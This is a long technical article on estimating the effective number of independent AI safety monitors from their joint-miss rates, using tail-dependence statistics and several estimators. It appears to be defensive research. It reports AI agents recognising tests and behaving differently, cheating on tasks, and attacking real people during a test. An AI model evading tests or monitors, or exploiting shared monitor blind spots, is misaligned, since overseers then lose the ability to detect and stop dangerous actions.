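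The effective count converges slowly to κ as the miss rate p falls. Siburg (2026), in *Comparing and measuring intermediate tail dependence*, derives the slowly changing factor for a normal pair, which shrinks like a power of 1/log(1/p) when r is positive. For r = 0.5, the tail order κ of a pair is 1.33, but with Siburg's factor the effective count is still about 1.37 at a miss rate of one in a trillion. At any miss rate an operator is likely to care about, κ understates the protection from monitors of this type.

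Two pairs with the same κ can also differ in their joint-miss rates. A normal pair with r = 1/3 has κ = 1.5, and so does a pair whose joint-miss rate is exactly p^1.5. When each monitor misses one case in a million, the normal pair has about half as many joint misses as the other pair. Siburg ranks pairs first by κ and then by the slowly changing factor, and proves that no single number can reproduce the whole ranking.

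The assumption of normality matters more than any of this. Some dangerous cases might be so odd that every monitor's score becomes erratic on them, with a common random factor stretching all the scores. One version of this model gives the Student t distribution. *Intermediate Tail Dependence* (Hua and Joe, 2012) shows that its tail order is 1. With r = 0.5 and four degrees of freedom, a fairly heavy-tailed case, χ for a pair is about 0.25. The effective count at one miss in a million is then 1.10, compared with 1.39 for normal scores with the same correlation. It would be hard to distinguish the two distributions using a few hundred ordinary cases.

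### Kish's effective sample size

Survey statisticians will recognise the formula for κ. If k measurements have equal variances and every pair has correlation ρ, then their average is as precise as the average of

k / (1 + (k−1)ρ)

independent measurements. This is Kish's effective sample size, from 1965. The match is no accident, because the derivation of κ turned on the variance of the average score. Both numbers level off in the same way as well. With r = 0.5, two monitors have a κ of 1.33, three have 1.5 and ten have 1.82, and no number of monitors can take it past 1/r = 2.

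The match holds only if the correlation in the formula is the latent one. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), Kohli applied Kish's formula to nine language-model judges, using the average correlation between their yes/no errors over all 36 pairs, and found that the panel was worth about two independent votes. That figure measures how much averaging the judges' votes reduces the error, not how often all nine are wrong together. For the pair with θ = 1.9, the correlation between yes/no misses at a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 is almost exactly 0.1. Kish's formula then gives 2/1.1 = 1.82 effective monitors, while the effective count for joint misses is 1.25.

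An effective number always depends on what the group is for. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) computes several from the same set of answers, given by 32 models on three language tasks. The panel was worth 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes based on its yes/no errors. It was worth 2.3 to 3.8 human labels when matched on accuracy in reproducing the spread of human opinion, and 4.2 to 6.5 when matched on the variety of its errors. None of these figures estimates a joint-miss rate.

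Averaging unequal correlations before applying the formula can even produce impossible values. Das and Fasen-Hartmann (2024), in *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management*, give the tail order for normal scores with any correlation matrix Σ:

κ = the smallest value of zᵀΣ⁻¹z over all z whose entries are at least 1

Each z is a combination of scores, in multiples of t, at which every monitor misses, and the minimum selects the most probable one. One of their examples applies when monitors A and B have a latent correlation of 0.6 and monitor C has a correlation of 0.85 with each of them. A and B together have κ = 1.25. Adding C leaves κ at 1.25, because when A and B both score t, the expected score of C is already 1.06t, so C will nearly always miss too. Kish's formula with the average correlation of 0.77 gives 1.19 for the three monitors, which would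 make them less effective together than A and B alone.

### Two extremal coefficients for the same monitors

The θ for alarms (high suspicion scores) gives the right count for a long attack, but the θ for misses (low scores) is misleading for a single decision.

If the suspicion scores themselves are max-stable, the θ for alarms gives the joint-miss rate of a single decision as well. On dangerous cases, F(x) at the alarm threshold is the miss rate p, and F(x)^θ is the joint-miss rate. So

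joint-miss rate = p^θ

exactly, at every threshold. The effective count is θ everywhere, and so κ = θ. Hua and Joe state this result in terms of copulas, which are joint distributions with the individual scales removed: the lower tail order of an extreme-value copula equals its extremal coefficient.

How often both monitors miss the same case therefore depends heavily on which end of the scores a reported value of θ describes. Suppose two monitors each miss 1 case in 10,000. If their suspicion scores are max-stable and θ for alarms is 1.9, both miss about 2.5 cases in 100 million. If 1.9 is instead the θ for misses, both miss 1 in 100,000, about 400 times as many.

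Scores for single commands need not be max-stable, however, and a max-stable model rules out the most worrying possibility, a feature that defeats every monitor in, say, 1 out of 1,000 dangerous cases. Siburg points out that every extreme-value copula has a lower tail order above 1 unless its variables are identical. If suspicion scores are max-stable, then, the fraction of misses that two non-identical monitors share must fall toward zero as misses become rarer.

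Fitting a max-stable model to the reversed scores allows for a common weakness but restricts each pair of monitors to one of two tail orders. Ferreira and Ferreira (2011), in *Extremal dependence*, note that a pair in such a model has η equal to either 1 or 1/2, so its tail order κ is either 1 or 2. The model therefore cannot reproduce the normal pair with r = 0.5, whose tail order is 1.33. For single decisions, it seems safest to measure the effective count at the threshold in use and to estimate κ separately when extrapolating to rarer misses.

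### When any failure counts and when all must fail

Correlated failures make redundant systems less reliable, but they improve some statistical guarantees for AI agents. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) explains why. The paper studies agents that first classify network traffic and then identify the type of attack. An error at either step spoils the result, so for given error rates, the agent fails less often when the errors tend to occur together. Under a one-alarm rule, where an alarm from any monitor is enough, an attack is missed only if every monitor fails, and correlation can make that more likely.

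Li proves that, compared with independence, positive dependence makes it less likely that at least one component fails and more likely that all of them fail. Li assumes a strong form of positive dependence called association, which means that any two quantities that never decrease when another component fails have a non-negative covariance. The paper gives an example of two steps that each fail 5 per cent of the time. The correlation between their failures is 0.298, the average over 12 combinations of model and dataset in Li's experiments.

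| | Independent | Correlation 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one fails | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Both fail | 0.25% | 1.67% |

The correlation lowers the chance of at least one failure by 15 per cent and multiplies the chance of a double failure by 6.7. If these two components were a pair of monitors under the one-alarm rule, their effective count would be 1.37. Li did not test a redundant system, so the figures for double failures were calculated from a measured correlation, not observed.

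### What pairs leave open

Positive correlation in every pair does not guarantee association or determine how often three components fail together. Li constructs two groups of three components, both with each component failing half the time, each pair failing together 27 per cent of the time, and a correlation of 0.08 within each pair. But all three fail together in 4 per cent of cases in one group and 27 per cent in the other, compared with 12.5 per cent under independence. The effective counts are 4.6 and 1.9, respectively.

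Li also derives the exact range of triple-miss rates that pairwise data allow, which is very wide when misses are rare. Suppose three monitors each miss 1 case in 100, and each pair shares 1 missed case in 1,000. The triple-miss rate can then be anything from zero, if the pairs share different cases, to 1 in 1,000, if they all share the same ones. The effective count is therefore at least 1.5, with no upper limit. A larger test set narrows this range only if the operator also counts the cases that all three monitors miss.

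Das and Fasen-Hartmann describe a group of three monitors in which the pairwise miss rates don't reveal that whenever two monitors miss a case, the third does too. Each case gets two independent random numbers and a third equal to the smaller of them. The three numbers are assigned to the monitors in random order as reversed scores, so a high number means a miss. If any two monitors miss, both original numbers must be high, so the smaller is high too and the third monitor also misses. When each monitor misses 1 case in 100, each pair misses 2.2 cases in 10,000, about twice the independent rate, which many evaluators would consider good. But the rate at which all three miss the same case is also 2.2 in 10,000.

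Checking triples does not fully solve the problem, because the same can happen with a fourth monitor. Das and Fasen-Hartmann prove that for any number m smaller than the size of the group, there are normally distributed scores for which each additional monitor helps in every subgroup of up to m monitors, but some subgroup of m + 1 includes a monitor that adds nothing in the limit. They wrote about losses spreading among banks and stock portfolios. Applied to monitors, their worst-case result means that if an evaluator has established asymptotic independence only for pairs, the chance that a third monitor misses when two others have missed could be anywhere up to 1.

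### Requiring two alarms

Some operators may want two alarms before they stop an action, to reduce the number of interruptions. If three monitors each flag 1 harmless action in 1,000 independently, a one-alarm rule stops about 3 in 1,000 and a two-alarm rule about 3 in a million. In exchange, a dangerous action now gets through when at most one monitor raises an alarm. For three monitors, the rate at which this happens is

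(sum of the three pairwise joint-miss rates) − 2 × (triple-miss rate)

Under the one-alarm rule, pairwise overlaps were harmless as long as the third monitor raised an alarm, but under the two-alarm rule they let dangerous actions through. With θ = 2.6 and a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, the group with three-way overlap lets through 2 dangerous actions in 100,000 under either rule, because any cause of failure shared by two of its monitors is also shared by the third. The group with pairwise overlap goes from 3.5 in a billion under the one-alarm rule to 4 in 100,000 under the two-alarm rule, and so from nearly 6,000 times safer than the other group to half as safe.

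Chiapino and colleagues use a coefficient that separates the two groups. It is the limiting chance that all the variables are extreme, given that at most one is not. It equals 1 for the group with three-way overlap and 0 for the group with pairwise overlap. An operator can read it as the share of actions missed by a two-alarm rule that a one-alarm rule would also miss.

A two-alarm rule also changes the benchmark for independent monitors. Three independent monitors let through about 3p² of dangerous actions, not p³, so dividing log(failure rate) by log(p) no longer gives 3. For normal scores with equal correlations, the exponent equals that of a group with one fewer monitor under the one-alarm rule. With r = 0.5, the exponent for three monitors drops from 1.5 to 1.33.

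If the operator blocks an action only when all three monitors raise an alarm, a miss by any one of them lets the action through. The θ for misses is the right measure here because the failure rate is the probability of at least one miss, which is about θp, or 2.6 in 10,000 for both groups.

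## Collecting the cases and scores

To calculate an effective count, an operator needs a table with one row for each dangerous case and one column for each monitor. This requires a definition of a dangerous case, a reliable label for each case, and a score from every monitor on every case. Wrong labels alone can lower the count for two independent monitors most of the way from 2 to 1.

### The same cases for every monitor

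Suppose one monitor misses 10 of 1,000 dangerous cases, and a second misses 10 of a different 1,000. Each has a miss rate of 1 in 100, but no case was scored by both monitors, so the joint-miss rate could be anything from zero to 1 in 100. The effective count could be 1, 2 or higher. Making the two test sets larger would give more precise miss rates but wouldn't narrow that range.

Even tests that look joint can measure something else. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, studied seven safeguards placed around a language model and separated three quantities:

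| Quantity | What the safeguards face | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-level co-vulnerability | A different input for each safeguard, aimed at the same kind of harm | Whether the same kinds of harm get past each of them |
| Prompt-level co-failure | The same input | Whether they miss it together |
| Assembled-stack residual | Inputs aimed at the whole system | How often harm gets past everything |

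The joint-miss rate measures how often safeguards fail on the same input. Two safeguards can be weak against the same harm without ever missing the same input. For example, each might let through requests for the same kind of fraud, but only in wordings the other would have caught. Neither kind of overlap is enough to determine how well the combined system will work, because one safeguard can change what the next one receives, and an attacker can look for inputs that get past all of them. Alotaibi and Ahmed's main finding was that no pair of safeguards shared detectably more weaknesses than two independent runs of the same attack did with no safeguard in place.

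### Choosing cases by their consequences

The *Technical primer* (2026) from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) notes that an agent's potential for harm grows with its access and with the stakes of the setting. A monitor's score may reflect neither. The command that deletes a production database can be identical to one that engineers run every day on a test copy, and a monitor that receives only the command will give both the same ordinary score. Extreme-value theory concerns extreme scores, but a catastrophic case need not have one. The operator should therefore define the population by what would happen if the action went ahead, for example as all commands that would irreversibly delete customers' data.

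Selecting cases by how suspicious they look removes the joint misses. Suppose that each of two monitors misses 100 of 10,000 dangerous actions, and that 10 of these are missed by both. If the operator collects only the actions on which at least one monitor raised an alarm, the sample excludes those 10, and the pair appears to have no joint misses. Searching the logs with another model also excludes them if that model misses the same actions.

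A search can also fail for more ordinary reasons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems during tests. An AI agent helped search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of transcripts that held a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and used its model Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This second search found no further incidents as severe. A web address is a good first criterion because detecting it doesn't depend on a model classifying the transcript as suspicious.

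### The mix of easy and hard cases

Suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous cases are hard, and that two monitors catch all the easy cases but each independently misses 20 per cent of the hard ones. Each monitor then misses 1 per cent of all cases and the two jointly miss 0.2 per cent, so the effective count is 1.35. On the hard cases alone, it is 2. In a benchmark where half the cases are hard, the same monitors at the same thresholds each miss 10 per cent and jointly miss 2 per cent, so the effective count is 1.70.

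All three figures are correct for their own mix of cases, but only the figure for the mix the operator expects in deployment shows how much protection to expect there. If the test set has a different mix, the operator can weight the easy and hard groups to match. Sorting cases into those groups by how often the monitors miss them would be circular. Alotaibi and Ahmed instead measured difficulty by how often attacks succeeded with no safeguard present.

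### Labels

Suppose an operator has 10,000 cases labelled dangerous, but 10 of them are harmless. Two independent monitors each miss 1 per cent of the truly dangerous cases, and both correctly do not flag the 10 harmless ones. The table shows 10 false joint misses and about one real one, and the effective count drops from 2 to 1.51. With 100 harmless cases, it drops to 1.17. These labelling errors look the same in the table as a weakness that the monitors share. Joint misses are few, so people can usually read all of them.

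The opposite error, labelling a dangerous case harmless, is harder to find because the case never enters the table. If the labeller is a language model with the same blind spots as the monitors, many of the omitted cases will be joint misses, and the effective number of monitors will be overestimated. People would have to read a sample of the cases labelled harmless to check for this.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a language model to grade whether responses were harmful, and measured its reliability. Given the same request twice, the grader changed its yes/no label in 4.7 per cent of 6,474 pairs. It refused to grade 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second model from another developer judged 167 of those harmful, so treating a refusal as "harmless" would have been a serious mistake. They had the grader judge each distinct response five times, took the majority, and gave identical responses the same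 label so that the grader's noise would not look like a difference between safeguards. Even when all five judgements were the same, a human annotator who could not see them agreed with the grader on only 63 of 80 responses.

A case belongs in the table only if it would lead to harm when nothing stops it. Alotaibi and Ahmed ran 800 inputs through each safeguard and also through the unprotected model. For one of the two models they studied, a probe blocked 514 of the inputs, but most of those would have failed anyway, so removing the probe barely changed which inputs led to harm.

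The label should not depend on what the agent believed, either. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. In replications, the model often concluded on invalid grounds that its targets were simulated. They recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

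### Single steps or whole trajectories

When a single irreversible command does the harm, that command is the natural unit. OpenAI argues that if harm takes many steps, one must also ask what outcome the sequence of actions is leading toward. The unit is then the trajectory, the agent's whole sequence of actions on a task.

Counting misses by step instead of by trajectory can make good monitors look useless. Suppose each attack takes 50 steps, only one of which looks unusual, and two monitors both raise an alarm on that step and no other. Counted by trajectory, both monitors catch every attack. But if the operator labels all 50 steps dangerous and counts by step, each monitor misses 98 per cent of them and the pair has an effective count of 1.

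The safest approach is to store the score for every step, along with its trajectory and the point after which the harm is irreversible. The monitor's score for a trajectory is the highest score before that point. The operator can then calculate the count by step or by trajectory, and won't mistake 200 attacks of 50 steps each for 10,000 separate cases. The test trajectories should also be about as long as real ones, because a monitor that works on 20 steps may fail on 2,000.

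### Scores, verdicts and ties

Yes/no verdicts are enough to calculate the joint-miss rate at the thresholds in use. Numerical scores are better because the operator can apply other thresholds afterwards, give all the monitors the same miss rate, and see how the effective number of monitors changes as misses become rarer. If one monitor is a person or a rule engine that gives only verdicts, the operator can set the other monitors' thresholds to match its miss rate.

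Some language-model judges use only a few score values. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with five values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, to identify harmful answers. Suppose such a monitor gives its lowest score to 2 per cent of dangerous cases and its second lowest to another 5 per cent. Its miss rate can then be 2 or 7 per cent, but not 1 per cent.

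Breaking the ties at random would give a miss rate of 1 per cent, but it would also make the monitors look more diverse than they are. If two identical judges give the lowest score to the same 2 per cent of cases, and a separate coin toss decides each verdict on those cases, each judge misses 1 per cent and both miss 0.5 per cent. Their effective count is 1.15, although the second judge adds nothing. Setting the other monitors to a miss rate of 2 per cent avoids this problem.

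### Common or deployed thresholds

The deployed thresholds determine the joint-miss rate the operator faces, but the effective count is meaningful only if all the monitors have the same miss rate. With numerical scores, the operator can calculate both the joint-miss rate and the effective count from the same table.

A threshold set on one population may give quite different error rates on another. Alotaibi and Ahmed set a probe to block 1 per cent of a collection of ordinary instructions, and the same threshold blocked 26 per cent of the harmless prompts in their benchmark. Miss rates could shift just as much, so the operator should set each monitor's miss rate on the dangerous cases in the table rather than take it from the monitor's documentation.

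### Monitors that vary from run to run

A language-model judge may give different verdicts on the same case, even with random sampling turned off. When Alotaibi and Ahmed reran 700 prompts this way, 6.3 per cent of the responses changed, because small differences in how the computer grouped the prompts affected which word the model chose when the options were almost equally likely.

If each monitor runs once per case in deployment, one run per case is also enough to estimate the joint-miss rate. Further runs show how much of the miss rate is due to chance. A judge with a fresh 1 per cent chance of missing each case counts as two independent monitors when run twice, but if it always misses the same 1 per cent of cases, the second run adds nothing. The effective count for two runs of one judge is therefore a useful baseline for a pair of different judges.

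In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that three language models' errors on arithmetic problems were mostly repeatable. They varied the names and numbers in fixed templates, and in one template about 82 per cent of a model's failures occurred with a single value, the fraction 2/7. Taking a majority vote over more runs concentrated the failures further, because it removed the random ones. An operator should use majority votes in the table only if the deployed monitor uses them too. A judge that misses a hard case in 20 per cent of single runs would miss it in only 5.8 per cent of majority votes over five runs.

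### Whether tests resemble deployment

The table is informative about deployment only if the agent produces similar dangerous actions there. This may not hold if the agent can recognise a test and change its behaviour.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema discusses an audit in which Anthropic looked inside its model Claude Mythos 5.2 for signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. Anthropic found such signs in 43 per cent of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether the effect made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

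Other evidence on the direction is mixed. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to one task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while its predecessor's hardly changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. But in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose did. The correct purpose and a false one moved the results in opposite directions.

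If an agent hides deliberate misconduct during tests, the table will contain mostly careless mistakes, and the monitors may miss the same careless mistakes more or less often than they would miss the same deliberate misconduct. If the agent's written reasoning mentions a test, every monitor that reads the reasoning has a clue that may be absent in deployment. The effective count could therefore be too high or too low.

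Building tests from real conversations can make them more realistic. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a new model replaces the replies in recent real conversations with its own. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 per cent of this simulated traffic as a test, compared with 5.4 per cent of real traffic and almost 100 per cent of traditional evaluations. The estimated rates of bad behaviour were typically off by a factor of 1.5. But the method cannot measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages, which presumably includes many of the actions an operator most wants to stop.

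### Sampling rare behaviour

Generating more output soon becomes too expensive. Kim and colleagues calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of 1 in a million takes about 10 million samples. Yet many requests can occasionally produce a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several models. One model gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of the requests on a single try, but to 74 per cent at least once in 10,000 tries.

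Importance sampling reduces the cost by drawing rare cases more often than they would naturally occur and then correcting for it. Angell and colleagues sample from a modified version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Each answer then gets the weight

weight = (chance under the original model) / (chance under the modified model)

The weighted average is correct on average if the modified model can produce every answer the original can. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, applied importance sampling to more than 300 events in two small models, some as rare as 1 in a billion, with independent estimates of the true probabilities to check against. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

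These methods estimate how often a model misbehaves. To estimate joint misses, the operator would run every monitor on the sampled cases and use the weights to calculate both the individual miss rates and the joint-miss rate. Suppose that an unusual kind of case makes up 1 in 1,000 dangerous cases, but half of a sample of 2,000. Each unusual case then has a weight of 0.002 and each ordinary one a weight of 1.998. Two monitors each miss 500 of the 1,000 unusual cases, with 400 misses in common. Each also misses 10 of the 1,000 ordinary cases, with none in common.

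Without the weights, each monitor appears to miss 25.5 per cent of cases and both appear to miss 20 per cent, for an effective count of 1.18. With the weights, each misses 1.05 per cent, both miss 0.04 per cent, and the count is 1.72. But the weighted count is sensitive to single cases. If the monitors had shared just one of their ordinary misses, that case would have outweighed all 400 unusual joint misses, and the count would have been 1.44.

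In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate many responses in parallel from an unmodified model. They pause at intervals to group the unfinished responses by how likely they seem to lead to the rare event. They copy responses in the promising groups and drop some from the crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is correct on average however they form the groups, although poorly chosen groups make it less precise. The same responses can be reused if the definition of the event changes, which would help in studying monitors because every new threshold changes which cases count as joint misses.

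Weights can only recover the distribution the researcher started from. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) generate prompts from an explicit mathematical distribution, which lets them calculate the chance of extreme behaviour and compare models on equal terms. They caution that these probabilities do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

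## Estimating the count and its uncertainty

Suppose an operator has collected 20,000 dangerous cases, each a separate single action, and three monitors have scored all of them. The operator lists the 200 cases that each monitor found least suspicious. Because every list has the same length, every monitor has a miss rate of 200/20,000, or p = 0.01. The three lists contain 430 distinct cases, and 30 cases appear on all three. The rest is arithmetic:

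θ for misses = 430 / 200 = 2.15

shared fraction of misses = 30 / 200 = 0.15

joint-miss rate = 30 / 20,000 = 0.0015

effective count = log(0.0015) / log(0.01) = 1.41

Three independent monitors would jointly miss only 20,000 × 0.01³ = 0.02 cases on average, so even one joint miss would be surprising. Under the one-alarm rule, the three monitors are equivalent to 1.41 independent monitors, not 2.15.

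These are rank counts, the simplest of several estimators. The others need different data or stronger assumptions:

| Estimator | Data | What it estimates | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank count, at least one list | Single cases | θ for misses | None at the chosen cut-off |
| Rank count, every list | Single cases | Shared fraction, joint-miss rate, effective count | None at the chosen cut-off |
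| Reciprocal mean | Highest score in each attack | θ for long attacks | Max-stable at every level |
| Censored likelihood | Highest score in each attack | θ for long attacks | Max-stable above a threshold |
| Madogram | Highest score in each attack | θ for long attacks | Max-stable at every level |
| Hill-type estimate | Single cases | Tail order κ | Joint-miss rate follows a power of p |

### Rank counts

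A rank count at the chosen cut-off describes the sample. Taking 0.15 as the limit χ assumes that the shared fraction stays at that value as misses become rarer, but it may keep falling.

The counts also show how the overlap is distributed. Three lists of 200 have 600 entries. If 30 cases are on all three lists and there are 430 distinct cases, then 110 cases must be on exactly two lists and 290 on only one.

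Counting ignores how extreme a case is once it is on a list. *Estimation of the Spectral Measure from Convex Combinations* (Oesting and Wintenberger, 2020) uses that information too. In a version based on ranks, each case gets a transformed miss score from each monitor, equal to 20,000 divided by its position on that monitor's list. A case in positions 40, 75 and 160 gets scores of 500, 267 and 125. Dividing by the largest gives ratios of 1, 0.53 and 0.25. Each monitor's average ratio over all cases that are extreme for at least one monitor tends to 1/θ, or 0.47 if θ is 2.15. Any weighted average of the monitors' ratios has the same limit, so Oesting and Wintenberger choose the weights that give the smallest variance.

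### Estimating θ from whole attacks

For long attacks, the relevant θ is the one for alarms. Suppose the operator also has recordings of 1,000 long attacks and keeps each monitor's highest suspicion score in each attack. These maxima account for alarms that cluster within an attack or arrive a few steps apart.

Smith's reciprocal-mean estimator works as follows.

1. Replace each maximum by its percentile u among that monitor's 1,000 maxima, and calculate −log(u). For any one monitor, these values have an average of about 1.
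2. For each attack, keep the smallest of the three values. If the percentiles are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the values are 0.51, 0.22 and 0.11, and the operator keeps 0.11.
3. Divide the number of attacks by the sum of the kept values. If the sum is 556, θ is 1,000/556 = 1.80.

This works because in a max-stable distribution the chance that all three percentiles are below u is u^θ. The kept value therefore exceeds x with probability exp(−θx), so its average is 1/θ. Smith fitted a standard extreme-value distribution to each gauge's yearly maxima instead of using percentiles, but the later steps are the same.

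The max-stable assumption makes the estimate more precise. If each monitor misses 5 per cent of attacks and θ is 1.80, all three miss only four or five of the 1,000. An effective count calculated from so few attacks has a standard error of about 0.16. The reciprocal mean uses all 1,000 attacks and has a standard error of about 0.06 if the distribution of each monitor's maxima is known.

But if θ varies with the threshold, the reciprocal mean combines values that the operator should keep separate. The operator can easily check for this. With θ = 1.80, all three maxima should be below their medians in about 287 attacks and below their 10th percentiles in about 16. If the operator finds 40 attacks with all three maxima below their 10th percentiles, the exponent at that level is log(0.04)/log(0.1) = 1.40, and the monitors give less protection against hard-to-detect attacks than they would if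 θ were 1.80.

Tawn and Schlather's likelihood estimator relies on the assumption only above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is each monitor's 90th percentile, where −log(u) is 0.105. In 173 attacks at least one monitor's maximum is above it. The other 827 attacks each contribute 0.105 to the sum, whatever their actual values, which makes 87.1. The 173 contribute their own kept values, say 9.0 in total. The estimate is

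θ = 173 / (87.1 + 9.0) = 1.80

Maximising the likelihood in R Documentation's *Estimators of the extremal coefficient* gives the formula. The page also rescales each monitor's values so that they average exactly 1. Without a threshold, every attack counts in the numerator and the formula becomes the reciprocal mean. A threshold keeps irregularities among low maxima from distorting the estimate. But the attacks that get past every monitor are the ones with low maxima, so an operator who wants to estimate their frequency still has to assume that θ holds for those attacks.

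The madogram compares percentiles directly. For two monitors, ν is half the average absolute difference between their percentiles, and

θ = (1 + 2ν) / (1 − 2ν)

Identical monitors have ν = 0 and θ = 1. The percentiles of independent monitors differ by a third on average, so ν = 1/6 and θ = 2. The larger of two numbers is their average plus half their difference, so the larger percentile averages 1/2 + ν. In a max-stable distribution it also averages θ/(θ + 1), and equating the two gives the formula. The highest percentile averages θ/(θ + 1) for any number of monitors, so if the highest of three averages 0.643, θ is 0.643/0.357 = 1.80. Davison and colleagues found that madogram estimators performed well for pairs of rain gauges.

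The madogram can be badly wrong when applied to single cases. For the earlier pair of monitors, which are independent except that both scores drop to 0 in 1 case in 1,000, it gives θ = 2.00, for the same reason that their correlation was close to zero. The rank count for misses gives about 1.5 when each monitor misses 2 cases in 1,000. Reversing the sign of both scores would not help, because it leaves the differences between percentiles unchanged. The madogram for a pair therefore gives the same θ for alarms and for misses, even when the true values differ.

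### Estimating the tail order

To estimate how quickly joint misses disappear as p falls, the operator can compare the joint misses at two cut-offs. Suppose that 13 cases are among the worst 100 for all three monitors, compared with 30 among the worst 200. Halving p has divided the joint misses by 2.31, so

κ = log(30/13) / log(2) = 1.21

Peng introduced this method for pairs, and Chiapino and colleagues extend it to groups of any size. With so few cases, a single joint miss more or less changes the estimate noticeably. If there were 12 joint misses in the worst 100 instead of 13, κ would be 1.32, and with 14 it would be 1.10.

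A Hill-type estimate uses the positions of all 30 joint misses. It takes the smallest of each case's three transformed miss scores, which comes from the monitor that found the case most suspicious. For the case in positions 40, 75 and 160, the smallest score is 125. It exceeds 100 because all three monitors put the case among their worst 200. The estimate of η, which is 1/κ, is the average over the joint misses of

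log(smallest transformed score / 100)

This case contributes log(1.25) = 0.22. If the 30 contributions average 0.80, η is 0.80 and κ is 1.25. The method assumes that the joint-miss rate is close to a power of p at every miss rate below the cut-off, and the slowly changing factor described earlier can bias the estimate. Chiapino and colleagues instead use the smallest score left out of the average as the cut-off, which makes little difference here.

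With 30 joint misses, the standard error of η is about 0.80/√30 = 0.15. A 95 per cent interval runs from 0.51 to 1, the maximum possible value, so κ could be anywhere from 1 to 1.95. The interval rules out independence, for which κ would be 3, but does not show whether the shared fraction of misses eventually falls to zero.

Chiapino and colleagues address that question by testing the hypothesis that the monitors share misses in the limit, which they reject if the estimate of η is far enough below 1. The reverse test, which starts from χ = 0, does not work with rank counts because the usual approximation for the estimate's sampling error then shrinks to zero. In the example, the estimate of η would have to be below about 0.75 to reject a lasting common weakness at the 5 per cent level, so 0.80 is not low enough. In Chiapino and colleagues' simulations, the test based on the Hill-type estimate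 was the most reliable overall at finding groups of variables with shared extremes.

### How many cases to count as extreme

An operator who only wants the effective count at the current miss rate doesn't need to choose a cut-off, because p determines the length of the lists. The operator does need to choose one to estimate κ or χ, or the effective count at a lower miss rate. Long lists give many joint misses and precise estimates, but they include fairly ordinary cases, where the overlap may differ from that in extreme cases. Short lists reduce this bias but contain few joint misses.

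The invented data might look like this at four cut-offs:

| Worst cases per monitor | Miss rate p | Joint misses | Shared fraction | Effective count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 232 | 0.23 | 1.49 | 1.44 to 1.53 |
| 200 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.15 | 1.41 | 1.33 to 1.50 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 13 | 0.13 | 1.39 | 1.28 to 1.50 |
| 20 | 0.001 | 2 | 0.10 | 1.33 | 1.15 to 1.64 |

A stability plot shows these estimates and their intervals at many cut-offs. The usual advice is to find a stretch where the estimate barely changes and use the longest lists within it. Here the effective count drifts slowly downward, as expected both for bell-curve scores and for monitors with a lasting common weakness, so a plot of the shared fraction or of κ is more informative. The shared fraction falls from 0.23 to 0.10, but the last row has only two joint misses, so the fraction might have levelled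 off at 0.15 or might still be falling towards zero.

A flat stretch is also weaker evidence than it looks, because neighbouring points on the plot share much of their data and their errors tend to go in the same direction. For example, the worst 100 cases are all among the worst 200. An operator who picks the most favourable cut-off after seeing the plot will overstate the protection. Fixing the cut-off in advance or reporting the whole range is safer.

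### Intervals for the effective count

The intervals in the table are exact binomial intervals. For the worst 20 cases, the operator observed 2 joint misses in 20,000 cases. The lower end of the interval for the joint-miss rate is 1.2 in 100,000, where the chance of two or more joint misses is 2.5 per cent, and the upper end is 36 in 100,000, where the chance of two or fewer is 2.5 per cent. Putting these rates into the formula for the effective count gives 1.64 and 1.15.

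The logarithm makes the uncertainty look smaller than it is. The ends of an interval from 1.15 to 1.64 differ by a factor of 30 in the joint-miss rate, which determines how many dangerous actions get through. Even with 30 joint misses, the ends of the interval differ by a factor of two in that rate. An operator should therefore report the interval for the joint-miss rate next to the one for the count.

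Narrowing the interval at p = 0.001 to about 0.1 on either side would take around eight joint misses, which means 80,000 cases at the observed rate. Once an operator has a few joint misses, the precision of the count depends mainly on the number of joint misses.

Binomial intervals treat p as known, but the cut-off comes from the data. With 20 cases on each list, a monitor's true miss rate at that cut-off could plausibly be between 0.6 and 1.5 in 1,000. This adds error, though less than having only two joint misses does. Resampling can account for this added error if the operator ranks the cases again in every new sample.

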